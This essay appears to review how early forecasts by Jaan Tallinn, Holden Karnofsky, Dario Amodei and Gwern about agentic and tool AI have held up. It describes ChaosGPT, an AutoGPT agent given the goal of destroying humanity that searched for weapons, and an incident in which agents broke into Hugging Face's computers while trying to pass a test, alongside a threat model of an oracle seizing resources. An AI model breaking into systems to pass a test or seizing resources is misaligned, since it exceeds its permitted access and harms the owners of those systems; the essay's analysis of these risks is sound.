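Tallinn's prediction about the "master function" has come true almost literally. In 2020, people connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of getting access to it. In March 2023, a developer released AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The loop was as easy to build as Tallinn had said. Within days, somebody had given AutoGPT the goal of destroying humanity and named the result ChaosGPT. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted some messages on Twitter, but the model was too weak for this to matter.

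Tallinn was also right that developers would use an unfinished AI to help build later versions. In his emails with Karnofsky, he pointed out that software teams are always looking for programming talent, and compared the practice to using a compiler to compile itself. He expected a long series of revisions rather than one algorithm that somebody types in and runs. Karnofsky agreed that teams would use the system, but bet that they would do it in clearly "safe" ways, such as asking it for improvements and considering the answers. AI laboratories now go much further by letting agents write and run much of their code.

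The runaway self-improvement that worried Tallinn most hasn't happened. Improving a model still takes a lot of computing power and months of human work, even with agents helping. In 2011 he also estimated at least a 10% chance that someone would create AGI within two decades, a period that ends in 2031. He gave Karnofsky's safe scenario less than a 1% chance, but that estimate is hard to score while people disagree about what would count as the first AGI.

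Tallinn fears that an oracle might seize resources just to work out an answer. The attack on Hugging Face is a partial parallel, since agents broke into the company's computers while trying to pass a test. But OpenAI had trained those agents to act and had given them tools. No base model that only returned probabilities has done anything comparable, so the case supports Tallinn's worry about agents more than his worry about prediction.

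Dario Amodei, who was on the original call, suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might, within a few years, find something that changed people's ideas about intelligent systems. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except possibly at Google, and would have looked to neuroscientists and AGI startups instead. Amodei's forecast has proved more accurate than most. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

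### Gwern's forecasts

Gwern predicted that customers would choose agents over tools unless the agents were considerably worse. For programming and office work, his prediction has held over the last three years. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he also listed regulation, fear of very bad outcomes and worries about many systems failing together as factors that might slow adoption without removing the pressure towards agents. The banks' response to the incidents of 2026 fits this closely.

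Gwern's claim that agents would also be more intelligent has held up less well, or at least has taken longer to prove right. Letting forecasters choose their own searches has brought modest gains, and language models got most of their early ability from predicting a fixed collection of text. Gwern had allowed for this, calling reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Developers now follow roughly that order, first training models to predict and then using rewards to train them to act.

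Weather forecasts and protein structures are the exceptions to his economic argument, because the prediction itself is often what people want. A driver may care only about arriving, but a biologist looking up a protein often wants to know its shape, and an agent can't add anything to that.
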